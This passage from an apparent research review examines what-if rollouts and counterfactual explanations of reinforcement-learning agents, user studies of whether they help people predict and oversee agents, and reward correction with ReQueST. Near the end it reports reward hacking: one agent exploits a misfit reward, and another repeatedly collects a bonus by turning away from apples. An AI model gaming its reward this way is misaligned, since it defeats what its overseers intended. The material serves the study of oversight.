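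The researchers also tried to change the agent's action by editing its planned movements. Editing the agent-movement channels directly worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% when using a probe. For box movements, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. They attribute the difference to the probes also relying on channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well without reliably identifying its cause.

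The most interesting finding for explanations is that the DRC agent's plan activations don't get weaker as a route gets longer, even though each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent usually avoids detours because the network extends every route a few squares at a time, and the short one connects to the target first. By exploiting this, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take the longer of two paths. A what-if rollout would show that a five-step detour loses 0.5 reward. The explanation "It took the short route to avoid losing 0.5" would match the agent's behaviour and the rewards, but misdescribe how the agent chose.

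### Edits that fade during a rollout

Changing a world model's prediction is harder because an edit can disappear as the rollout continues. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how long edits last. They edited a model's internal state at one step, then let the model continue by itself with the same actions and random noise as an unedited copy.

In one example from CoinRun, a platform game, replacing part of the state with the values that the real observation would have produced raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so the gain had shrunk from 24.2 points to 8.7. The gain in this example was unusually large. For the same model and game, the average was 6.17 points at the edit and 3.35 over the following eight steps.

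Edits of this kind improved later predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, though in five the benefit shrank as the horizon grew. But they require the real observation, which is unavailable for a foil the agent didn't take. Yao and colleagues therefore fitted ten kinds of editor that estimate the right change from examples. These recovered little of the benefit, and the best of them beat the replacement in only one combination. Of the 90 fitted editors, 25 improved predictions on the data used to select them but worsened them on new data.

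None of this tests an agent's reasons, since the actions were fixed throughout, but it does show how such a test could fail. Suppose an engineer edits a planning robot's imagined corridor so that the floor is dry, and the robot still goes the long way. Slipping may never have been its reason, or the edit may not have lasted. The slip happens at step 2, and if the imagined floor is wet again by then, the robot has received much the same prediction as before.

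Before interpreting an unchanged action, the engineer should check that the edited rollout no longer contains the slip and that its score has risen. The engineer should also check which part of the state carries the edit forward, which was mainly the memory in DreamerV3 and the newest frame in DIAMOND, a diffusion world model. Random edits of the same size should serve as a control, because a large enough edit may change the action regardless of what it represents.

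An agent like WebDreamer makes its predictions in text, so a tester can rewrite one and run the judge again. With MuZero, a tester can change the predicted reward or value before the search uses it. Either change tests whether the agent responds to the predicted outcome, and is easier than editing the whole imagined world convincingly.

### Removing the planning step

Removing the rollouts shows whether a choice needed planning, but not which part of the imagined future mattered. It can also give the opposite result from editing them. For example, if a robot plans but its learned policy also favours the long corridor, it still goes the long way with planning switched off. If an engineer instead leaves planning on and edits the imagined short corridor to be worth 8, the robot switches to the short one. The rollouts could have changed the choice but happened to favour the same corridor as the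 learned policy, so "it checked and found no reason to change" would be a fair explanation.

Recent work on robots shows that a removal test can mislead in another way. A world action model predicts a video of the future together with the robot's next movements. *Fast-WAM* (2026) skipped video prediction while the robot acted and found that performance remained competitive. Leaving video prediction out of training did much more harm. But *GlanceWAM* (2026) reported that imagining the future during the task improved results in a simulated kitchen by 7.8%.

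*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared otherwise matched models with and without the imagined video. On familiar tasks, the robot succeeded 97.75% of the time with the video and 96.85% without it. When the researchers changed things such as the lighting, camera or layout, success was 67.7% with the video and 53.8% without. On tasks that appeared in training only as videos without recorded actions, it was 69.9% with the video and 5.9% without. Testing only familiar tasks would have suggested that the imagined future was irrelevant.

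The researchers then ran only the first of the ten passes that turn random noise into a video, when the future frames are still pure noise. Almost all of the benefit remained, and the other nine passes added at most 1.8 percentage points in any of the four settings they tested. The robot's performance therefore depends on something the network computes in the first pass, and hardly at all on the finished video. An explainer would naturally show that finished video. It would pass a crude removal test, because performance drops when the whole process is removed, even though the video's visible content has almost no effect on success.

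### Are post-hoc rollouts just stories?

Critics can dismiss any explanation made after the fact as a story that fits the behaviour. This objection is most convincing against methods such as the rationale generation of Ehsan and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues cite as an example of explanations generated directly in natural language. Rationale generation trains a system to produce explanations that sound like a person's, and an explanation can sound right without reflecting the agent's reasons. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* made a related point about saliency maps, which it treats as a source of hypotheses that still need testing.

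A post-hoc rollout is more closely tied to the agent than a generated rationale is, because the agent's real policy picks every action after the forced one. If the model is accurate, the rollout is good evidence of what the agent would do next. Presenting the imagined fall as the reason for the first action goes beyond this evidence.

Defenders reply that some agents learned from the same model that generates the explanation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) train a world model that records which variables affect which others and use it to train the policy. To explain an action, they simulate the most likely trajectory and trace a chain of effects from the action to the rewards. They argue that using one model for both purposes makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention.

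This reply is right about where the agent's dispositions come from. If a policy trained on imagined trajectories and often slipped in the short corridor, those slips helped teach it to avoid the corridor. Even an accurate outside simulator can't support that claim. But imagined futures can shape a policy without the policy using them afterwards, so "intention" is too strong a word for what the rollout shows.

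The reply is also weaker for the foil than for the chosen action. As the policy improves, the foil appears less often in imagined rollouts, so the agent may avoid the short corridor because of a few early rollouts from a cruder model. Or the short corridor may hardly have appeared in the rollouts at all, and the policy learned only that the long one works. A new rollout of the fall would look the same in either case.

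Retraining could tell these apart. An engineer would change the model so that the imagined short corridor is safe, train new copies of the policy on the changed model, and see whether they take the corridor more often than copies trained on the original. Several copies of each are necessary because training varies with the random start. Adding a penalty for dying, which stopped the Crafter agent from walking into lava, was the same kind of test, but it changed the reward instead of the imagined events.

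Without such a test, it is fair to caption a post-hoc rollout from a Dreamer agent "The model used to train the policy predicts a fall here," but "The robot avoided the corridor because it expected to fall" is still a hypothesis.

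## Test whether people predict the agent better

A building manager asks why the wet-floor robot never takes the short corridor, watches rollouts in which it sometimes slips there, and finds them convincing. A week later the floor is dry, the robot takes the short corridor, and the manager reports this as a fault. The rollouts were accurate about the corridor and reflected the robot's reasons, but they didn't help the manager predict what the robot would do on a dry floor.

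Asking the manager to rate the explanation would not have revealed this. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that ratings record only people's opinions, and that researchers should also measure whether an explanation changes what people do. For a what-if rollout, the obvious measure is whether people predict the agent better after seeing it.

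### Pick the task

The table applies several tasks from Gyevnar and Towers to the robot, along with others that researchers have used or planned.

| Task | Example | What speaks for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | The floor has dried. Which corridor will the robot take? | Easy to score in almost any environment | People may guess it, and one action reveals little about a long plan |
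| Preference | Does the robot care more about saving time or about not slipping? | Tests whether people understand a trade-off | Needs agents with known, separate rewards |
| Goal | Is the robot trying to reach the charger or to avoid people? | Covers the agent's whole behaviour | Someone has to train an agent for each goal |
| Success | Will the robot reach the charger? | An overseer needs to know this before stepping in | Easy to guess if the agent nearly always succeeds |
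| Required change | What would make the robot take the short corridor? | Running the policy shows whether an answer is right | A counterfactual state gives the answer away |
| Comparing agents | Which of two robots should carry urgent parcels? | Close to a real decision | Also tests knowledge of the environment |

People can improve at one of these tasks without improving at another. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler et al., 2023) tested explanations that alter the present state and show no future. Its image generator edits a Pacman frame to try to make the agent choose a different move. For example, if the agent takes the shortest path once a ghost is removed, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

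The researchers trained three agents with different rewards, showed people five frames from each, and asked which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy. People who saw only the frames and the agent's moves scored an average of 0.80 out of 3. The average was 1.18 for people who also saw altered frames from an older method, and 1.65 for those who saw altered frames from GANterfactual-RL. The GANterfactual-RL score is surprisingly good, because in a separate test only 46–59% of its altered frames made these agents take the intended action.

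The participants then chose which agent should play for them, either to survive longer or to score more points. The explanations made no significant difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that this task also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score many points by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

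Gajcin and Dusparic found a similar split with RACCER, which searches for altered states that the agent could actually reach. In their game, an agent on a small grid has to shoot a dragon and can chop down trees or walls that block its shot. For each of two agents, people studied ten states with explanations and then predicted the agent's action in ten new ones. They were right 76.2% of the time after RACCER's explanations and 70.9% after GANterfactual-RL's. But when they picked the better agent for a particular aim, they were right only 53.2% of the time with RACCER and 58.6% with GANterfactual-RL, a difference that was not significant. Every participant received one of the two kinds of explanation, so the study can't show whether either was better than no explanation.

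### Ask about new situations and work out what guessing would score

A rollout of the chosen action contains the agent's next move, so asking people to predict that move tests only whether they looked at the rollout. The test should use situations for which they have seen no explanation, preferably ones where the agent's reason affects what it does.

A dry floor is a good test case for the robot. It can also expose an unfaithful explanation, because people who believed the video of the fall will wrongly expect the habit robot to switch corridors.

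The test cases also need to be balanced. With two corridors, guessing at random gets half the answers right. But if the robot takes the long corridor in nine of ten test cases, anyone who always answers "long" scores 90% without understanding the robot.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) separated familiar situations from new ones. It explained an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, using a hand-drawn graph of which quantities each action affects. The system learns equations for the size of these effects during training. If a user asks why the agent builds supply depots instead of barracks, the system follows both actions through the graph and reports where their effects differ. It answers that having more supply depots serves the agent's goal of destroying more units and buildings. This explanation describes the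 consequences of actions but doesn't show a trajectory.

The researchers divided 120 people equally into four groups, three given different kinds of explanation and one given none. Everyone watched five clips, then predicted the agent's next action in eight others. In four of these, the explanations had already covered the agent's reason. In the other four, people had to combine reasons from different clips, and they did slightly worse. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so the maximum score was 16. The average was 10.9 with the causal explanations, 10.2 with a more detailed version, 9.0 with explanations that named only the relevant variables, and 8.5 with no explanation.

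Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so 8.5 is less impressive than it looks. People seldom gave that answer, and the scores amount to about 68% correct with the causal explanations and 53% without explanations. This is fairly good evidence that describing consequences helps people predict an agent, though someone has to draw the graph first.

### Give the control group equally rich material

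Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group with no explanation, to show how well people predict the agent from common sense and from watching it. But a group with an explanation may do better simply because it received more information. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that many studies of interactive explanations have this problem. They gave 64 people equivalent information about a classifier and varied only who controlled the explanation's settings. Control changed how people explored the explanations, but not how well they understood the classifier.

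For a what-if rollout, a second control group could watch an equally long video of the agent's ordinary behaviour. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) took a similar approach, comparing four ways of choosing side-by-side demonstrations to show people how an agent's policy had changed. These included pairs from the same situation and pairs from random ones. Pairs with a salient contrast helped people judge the change better and countered the assumption that feedback always improves an agent. The choice of comparison evidently matters, as well as the amount of material.

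Unequal information makes one of the most encouraging results for what-if trajectories hard to interpret. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra predictor for each source of reward, such as a goal or a type of obstacle, while the agent learns:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

r_c is the reward from source c, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Taking the absolute value turns a penalty into a measure of influence. When a user asks why the agent didn't go up, the method simulates both the agent's choice and the alternative, averages each predictor along each path, and describes the difference in words. The answer might be that the alternative passes close to dangerous blue obstacles and the agent's path seems safer.

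Because a predictor takes the maximum, it measures how near a danger is, not how likely the agent is to run into it. In the building without one-way doors, a robot that had just entered the long corridor would still have a high value for slipping, since it could turn around and head for the wet patch.

In the experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on a grid that contained coloured shapes, some of them dangerous. In the first round, the software decided which shape was dangerous only after each person had answered, so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. People then received their explanation and made predictions for two more grids, where the same shape was dangerous. The numbers who got both right were:

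- 18 of 21 with Experiential Explanations
- 14 of 21 with the agent's average value for each path
- 12 of 19 with a heat map of the agent's values
- 11 of 20 with no explanation

Guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Only the difference between the first group and the last was statistically significant.

The comparison favors the method because its explanations named the dangerous shape, while the other groups had to work it out. Telling people "The agent avoids blue squares" might have worked just as well without any what-if trajectory. The group that received average values also saw both paths drawn on the grid but did only slightly better than the group with no explanation, so the words seem to have mattered more than the alternative path.

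Groups of 20 are also too small to detect anything but a large effect. If each person answers one question, a study needs about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in prediction accuracy from 60% to 75%. Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed.

### What-if videos with and without reward bars

Amitai and colleagues tested what-if videos more directly. They trained three driving agents with different reward weights for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-most lane. People saw four situations for each agent, then judged which of two rewards had more weight for that agent.

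In the first study, 115 people each received one kind of material: COViz's what-if videos, bars that split the agent's expected reward by source, both together, or a summary of clips with neither. They answered 42% of questions correctly with the videos, 45% with the bars, 64% with both and 31% with the summary. In the second study, 49 people each saw the videos, the bars and the combination, for a different agent each time, and answered 40%, 48% and 63% correctly. The combination always came last, so practice may have raised its score. The first study doesn't have this problem and gave almost the same result.

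The chance level is unclear. Amitai and colleagues describe the videos and the bars as better than random, but both scored below 0.5, the pure-guessing score for a choice between two rewards. If people could also answer that the agent had no preference, chance would be about 0.33 and the description would be right. The summary's average score of 0.31 suggests there was some such option, because guessing at two-way questions would very rarely produce an average that low.

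Alternatively, the clips may have misled people. One agent valued the rightmost lane most, but it had to change lanes to get there, so a viewer could easily conclude that it liked changing lanes. The combination helped most with this agent. The combination beat chance whichever chance level is right, but the videos alone may have helped a little or made people do worse than a coin toss.

The combined display also contained information that neither separate display had. People who saw only the bars saw them for the agent's chosen action, while the combined display also showed bars for the alternative action. Some of the improvement may therefore come from comparing the two sets of bars rather than from the video. A group that saw both sets of bars and no video would have shown whether it did.

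Adding displays can also overload people. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, gave 124 people saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither while they watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The people who saw both were the only ones who described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. But the people who saw both also reported a disproportionate mental load, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

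### Measure satisfaction, but don't rely on it

If Amitai and colleagues had asked only for preferences, they would have dropped their best display. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the videos first and 26 ranked the combination last. One called it too confusing. In the first study, satisfaction was highest for the summary, at 5.4 out of 7, although people who saw it gave the fewest correct answers. The differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant, so the ratings did not reflect the large difference in accuracy.

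Ratings can also fail to reflect a real improvement. In Madumal and colleagues' study, causal explanations helped people predict the agent better, but people who saw them did not rate their own understanding significantly higher than people without explanations did.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared people's accuracy with their confidence in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people single moments from the game with an explanation and asked which goal the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

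People answered correctly 53.0% of the time when they saw a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training, 34.9% with a summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a description of its next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map. The two explanations that covered the future did best. However, the reward summary was clearly better than guessing only for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which people could recognize by its negative rewards.

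People rated the video 3.56 out of 5 for helping them understand the goal, and the description of the next action 3.50. With the description, they were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were right. Someone deciding whether an agent is safe to use could be worse off with an explanation like this than with none, since it creates confidence without much knowledge.

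Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may not use an explanation they dislike. It is best to ask people how confident they are after each prediction, so that confidence can be compared with accuracy for each answer.

### What people have been able to predict

| Explanation | Comparison | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What-if videos (Amitai and colleagues, study 1) | Reward bars; both; summary | 115, online | Which of two rewards a driving agent prefers | Videos 0.42, bars 0.45, both 0.64, summary 0.31 |
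| What-if videos (study 2) | Reward bars; both | 49, online | The same | Videos 0.40, bars 0.48, both 0.63 |
| Simulated paths compared in words (Alabdulkarim and colleagues) | Average values; heat map; none | 81, online | Up or down on two new grids | Both right: 86%, against 67%, 63% and 55% |
| Causal chains (Madumal and colleagues) | Detailed version; relevant variables; none | 120, online | Next action in StarCraft II | 10.9 out of 16, against 10.2, 9.0 and 8.5 |
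| Video of a similar moment (Towers and colleagues) | Expected rewards; next action; saliency map | 100, online | Which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent has | 53.0%, against 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5% |
| Saliency map with reward bars (Anderson and colleagues) | Each alone; none | 124, in a lab | Describing an agent and predicting its next action | Better descriptions than with none; sometimes the worst predictions |
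| Altered states, GANterfactual-RL (Huber and colleagues) | Older method; none | 81, online | Which objects matter to three Pacman agents | 1.65 out of 3, against 1.18 and 0.80 |
| Altered states, RACCER | GANterfactual-RL | 121, online | Next action on a small grid | 76.2%, against 70.9% |

No study in the table clearly shows that a what-if rollout helps by itself. Alabdulkarim and colleagues come closest, but their method also gave a reason in words. In Amitai and colleagues' studies, the videos were reliably useful only when shown with reward bars. Towers and colleagues' videos helped on their own, but they were recordings of the agent's behaviour with no alternative shown. A video also shows much more of an agent than a saliency map of one moment does. The causal chains, which contained no rollout, helped people predict the agent. A sensible default is to show the what-if rollout with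 a short account of which rewards differ and why.

All these agents played small games or drove in a simplified simulator, and all but one of the studies recruited people online. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' experiment took about 10 minutes, and Madumal and colleagues' took about 40. Someone who oversees the same robot for months will learn much of its behaviour by watching it, so an explanation may add less. But they also have time to learn a display that confuses a newcomer.

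None of these studies showed people a rollout from a learned world model. The paths and videos came from simulators or recordings, so participants never saw blurred frames or vanishing obstacles. Singh and colleagues found that a reverse world model improved people's understanding of a policy, but it produces altered states, not futures. Researchers could easily extend the existing designs by giving one group rollouts from a model known to miss the wet patch. If that group predicts the robot's behavior worse than people given no explanation, the rollouts are doing harm.

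Experts are also rare in these studies. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) tested plain-language explanations on seven developers of reinforcement-learning models and seven end users of their models. That is enough people to find out what confuses developers, but too few to measure a moderate improvement in how well they detect faults.

In 2024, Wenninghoff planned a study that would have addressed both gaps. People experienced in training agents would watch an agent and judge whether it could solve its task, with and without seeing the future imagined by its own world model. In a second study, end users would predict the agent's next actions and rate their confidence. Neither study seems to have been published. Wenninghoff and Schwammberger have since demonstrated a contrastive version of the method on several goal-oriented tasks. Wenninghoff also raised the possibility that imagined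 futures give people false confidence, but did not plan to investigate it. Given the Ms. Pacman results, that should be one of the first things to test.

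## Use what-if trajectories to diagnose and correct behaviour

A building manager wants faster deliveries and would like the robot to use the short corridor. There are four things that someone could change.

| What to change | Example | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings | Dry the floor | Anyone in the building |
| The next action | Take the controls and drive the robot down the short corridor | An operator |
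| The reward | Raise the cost of each step from 0.5 to 1 | A developer |
| The policy | Retrain it with the door to the short corridor unlocked | A developer |

The right fix depends on why the robot takes the long corridor. Drying the floor is enough if the robot is avoiding a wet floor, but a robot that takes the corridor out of habit needs retraining. A new reward takes effect immediately if the robot plans its moves by comparing the total rewards of imagined trajectories. Otherwise, it has no effect until someone retrains the policy.

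A correction can also change the robot's behaviour without improving the result. With a penalty of 1 per step, the long corridor has an expected return of 10 − 8 = 2.0 and the short one has 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−12) = 2.4. The robot therefore switches to the short corridor, where it still slips on one trip in five.

### Change the surroundings

People who use an agent usually can't retrain it, but they can often change its environment, for example by moving an object or drying a floor. Singh and colleagues designed their reverse world model for these users. The researchers train it alongside DreamerV3's ordinary world model, using the same stored experience.

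1. Copy the stored sequences of images and actions, leave out the rewards and the signals that an episode has ended, and reverse the order.
2. Shift the actions by one place, so that each image is paired with the action that led to it.
3. Train a second model on these reversed sequences to predict the earlier state from the later state and the action between them.

When a user names a foil, the reverse model works back from the state that the foil would have led to. Because the model learned from the agent's experience, its output should resemble situations in which the agent took the foil and reached that state. Singh and colleagues therefore present the generated image as what the agent expected to see. A user can compare this image with the real scene, look for the difference and remove it.

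They tested these images on 70 people recruited online. Each person watched videos of an agent failing to make coffee in four versions of a Crafter kitchen, and saw four snapshots from each video. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that people couldn't work out the answers from common sense. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with an image from the reverse world model. People then chose one of four objects and one of four phrases to describe what had gone wrong, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

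| What the researchers had changed | Correct with the images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The people who saw the images were also more satisfied, reported a lower workload and took no longer to answer. They trusted the agent more, which may not be a good result, since the agent had failed in every scenario they watched.

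The difference in accuracy is large, but the experiment made the task unusually easy for the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted each agent by training it in a kitchen that never changed, so its reverse world model was trained only on that kitchen in its original state. The generated image was therefore likely to show the original kitchen, and people could find the fault by spotting what had changed. A photograph of the kitchen before the change might have helped just as much. The study can't rule this out because the control group had no comparable material.

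The method also doesn't check that the policy would choose the foil in the state shown. The reverse model learns which states came before an action in the stored experience, including actions from early in training that the finished policy would never take. If the robot's only trips down the short corridor were 20 early experiments, the model may produce the lobby exactly as it looks today as the state before such a trip. Even a perfect pair of models would often make the method fail. The ordinary model would go one step forward from the present state, and the reverse model would go one step back to the same state, where the agent did not choose the foil.

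In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) use the agent's own action probabilities to search for the smallest change to a game image that makes the policy pick the foil, the alternative action being asked about. They showed 60 people two agents playing Space Invaders, one of which couldn't see its own ship. After watching videos, 17 of the 30 people in one group identified the flawed agent, but none could name the flaw. After the same group saw 20 altered images, 27 identified the agent and 60% named the flaw.

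The other 30 people saw real game images instead of generated ones. For each situation, the researchers picked the most similar recorded image in which the agent had acted differently. In this group, the number who identified the flawed agent fell from 19 to 14. This is a better control than Singh and colleagues had, because both groups received the same amount of material. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the recorded images, which were often not very similar to the original situation.

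Nobody in either study corrected an agent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and offer correction only as a possible use. A direct test would let people rearrange the kitchen, then count how often the agent made coffee. It should also count any new problems the changes cause. For example, locking the long corridor reliably sends the robot down the short one, where it slips on a fifth of its trips.

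### Change the next action

An operator who can take over from an agent needs to know which action to replace and what to replace it with. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) starts from a failure such as a car crash, goes back a fixed number of steps, and searches for a different sequence of actions that would have avoided the failure. It evaluates each sequence on five criteria.

- Validity: the new sequence avoids the failure under the same chance events, such as the same behaviour by other drivers.
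- Proximity: the new actions are close to the old ones. If the actions are numbers, this is the average size of the change.
- Sparsity: few actions change.
- Stochastic uncertainty: the new sequence also avoids the failure under other chance events. Despite the name, a high score is good.
- Recency: the changes come late, because people tend to imagine undoing the most recent events. The printed formula seems to lack a weight for time, but its scaling factor suggests that changing the action i steps before the failure should cost 2i / (k(k + 1)), where k is the number of steps searched. With k = 5, changing the last action costs 1/15 and changing the first costs 5/15.

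An operator needs to know both whether a manoeuvre would have worked in that day's traffic (the individual counterfactual question, measured by validity) and how reliably it would work as traffic varies (the interventional question, measured by stochastic uncertainty). A manoeuvre that would have worked only in that day's traffic doesn't show the operator what to do tomorrow.

ACTER makes slightly altered copies of the original sequence, mixes and mutates them over several generations, and discards any that still fail. Because the criteria conflict, it keeps sequences that no other sequence beats on every remaining criterion, instead of combining the criteria into one score. The user might then be able to choose between braking early, which is safer, and changing lanes late, which alters less of the original sequence.

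In a highway simulator, ACTER found ways to avoid 89% of 247 crashes. The best of five simpler methods, which picked one important action and tried random replacements, reached 53%. ACTER's solutions also worked in 85% of simulated traffic conditions, compared with 61–76% for the others. In a second task, growing a tomato plant, it found a solution for all 62 failures, but the reported score for other weather conditions was 0.0. Taken at face value, this means the solutions would have saved the plant only in the weather that actually occurred.

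None of this explains why the agent chose the actions that led to the crash, but someone who wants to take over may not need to know that. ACTER needs only the actions and a simulator, so it works on any policy.

Gajcin and Dusparic then tested whether people could learn from these explanations. They split 60 people into two groups and showed each person ten crashes. Both groups saw which earlier action to change, but only one saw what to do instead. Everyone then watched new crashes without explanations and chose which action to change and what to replace it with.

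| | Action and replacement shown | Only the action shown |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty action | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Corrected it | 17.0% | 18.5% |

Seeing the replacements made no significant difference to either score. Each group of 30 people answered nine scored questions, so the gap in the first row is one answer out of 270. People who saw the replacements still rated their explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent.

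### Why the two studies may disagree

Singh and colleagues' participants could look at the explanation while they diagnosed the failure it explained. When an image included a missing stove, they could practically see the answer. Gajcin and Dusparic's participants had to apply what they learned from ten explained crashes to new ones, which is much harder. A fairer comparison would test each kind of explanation on both the failure it explains and a new one.

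The control groups also differed. Singh and colleagues compared their images with no explanation, whereas both of Gajcin and Dusparic's groups learned which action to change. The ACTER result therefore shows only that also telling these participants the better action didn't help them, not that explanations are useless.

The difficulty of the material probably mattered too. A kitchen with one altered object is easy to compare with a picture, whereas a crash involves several moving cars and a chain of decisions. The researchers also chose test cases in which only one alternative sequence worked. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task was too complex for nonexperts to learn from counterfactuals alone.

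### What false confidence does to oversight

Gajcin and Dusparic describe their result as a sign of false confidence, which earlier research had found with counterfactual explanations of other kinds of AI system. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because participants rated only at the end whether the explanations had made them more confident. The study did not measure their confidence in each answer or whether they would have taken control more often.

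If they would have, the consequences could be serious. Suppose two overseers each pick the right override 18% of the time. A cautious one who steps in 20 times is wrong about 16 times, while a more confident one who steps in 60 times is wrong about 49 times. In the study, every clip ended in a crash, so a wrong answer could hardly have made things worse. But most of the moments a real overseer watches would end well without help, and a wrong override can cause an accident the agent would have avoided.

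False confidence can also lead an overseer to do too little. If they wrongly believe they know when the robot will slip, they may stop watching it on days that seem safe.

One remedy is to test the override before carrying it out. The overseer proposes an action, the software simulates it under many traffic conditions, and the screen shows how often it ends in a crash. This uses the rollouts to check the overseer's idea rather than to teach them about the agent. It would require an accurate simulator and enough time, so it suits a delivery robot waiting in a lobby better than a car about to crash.

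### Correct the reward by judging imagined behaviour

Some failures come from the reward. If the robot's developers forget to penalize slipping, the robot misses only the reward for charging when it slips, and it may take that risk too often. Developers usually discover such an omission by letting the robot fall. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method called ReQueST, which shows people imagined behaviour instead.

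ReQueST begins with a model of how the environment responds to actions, which it uses to generate imagined trajectories. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average prediction gives the reward. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The agent then plans with the environment model and the reward networks, choosing actions whose imagined results have the highest predicted reward.

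People's time is expensive, so the method searches for trajectories that are worth labelling. It looks for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how informative the trajectory is, p is its probability according to the environment model, and λ controls how realistic it has to be. There are four versions of J. The examples come from a car-racing game.

| What the search maximizes | Why a person should see it | Example |
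|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the four networks | The label will settle something | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | The network may be rewarding the wrong thing | The car drives along the road and turns |
| Predicted penalty | Unsafe behaviour is rare in ordinary data | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Difference from earlier trajectories | The labels should cover a wide range of behaviour | The car stays still |

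The search for high predicted reward can expose reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map. The first demonstrations approached the goal from the lower left, and the reward networks wrongly learned to predict more reward the farther the agent went up and to the right. The highest-scoring imagined positions were therefore in the upper right corner, far beyond the goal. Labelling them as neutral fixed the error before the agent acted on it.

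The same map contained a trap that the agent was unlikely to meet in training but had to get around in the final test. ReQueST's reward model recognized all the unsafe positions, and the agent never entered the trap. When the labels came only from real trajectories in the training environment, the agent failed 75% of the time.

This demonstrates the idea well, but it is an easy case. Reddy and colleagues programmed the map's dynamics by hand, and each query was a single jump that could land anywhere, however unrealistic. A program with access to the true reward simulated the user. In the racing game, where a learned model generated images, unrealistic trajectories were hard to interpret and strictly realistic ones worked best. When the final test on the map started from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than labelling real trajectories.

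### From simulated users to people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent saw a 3D arena from its own viewpoint and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Labelling took another 10 hours. While watching an imagined video, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near the edge. The first 500 videos showed random actions, and the next 200 showed behaviour that the reward model scored especially high or low.

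The resulting agent ate two apples on average. A standard agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times while learning to avoid the edge. Across arena sizes, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors collecting data. Repeating the procedure without the trajectories that contained falls made no significant difference to the final agent's safety.

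In another version, two red blocks transmitted the reward to the standard agent, and the reward increased as the blocks moved farther apart. The agent learned to push the blocks apart and ate hardly any apples. ReQueST's agent avoided the blocks more often and could still do the task, because its reward came from people's judgements of what the videos showed.

The agent chose its actions by imagining 128 random trajectories, each 100 steps long, and following the best one for 50 steps. Rahtz and colleagues used the rejected trajectories, which are decision-time rollouts, to find faults. In one case, the agent had an apple in view but turned around and left. The rejected rollouts included trips to the apple, so the agent had evaluated that option, but the reward model had failed to respond to the apple. This is probably the best example of a what-if trajectory leading to a correct diagnosis,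 because the rollouts were the alternatives that the agent actually compared.

They also started the world model from the moment of a failure and steered it by keyboard while watching a graph of the predicted reward. If the agent stopped just short of an apple, they could steer it through the last few steps and see whether the image became distorted or the predicted reward failed to rise. The first fault requires a better world model, and the second requires better labels.

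One fault came from a bonus that the researchers programmed on top of the learned reward. The curves rewarded being near an apple, not eating it, so the researchers added a bonus of 100 for moments when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent learned to collect the bonus repeatedly by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, which made the predicted reward drop. The imagined videos had apparently been optimized for the learned reward alone, so they could not reveal this behaviour. A search for reward hacking should use the complete score that the agent will maximize.

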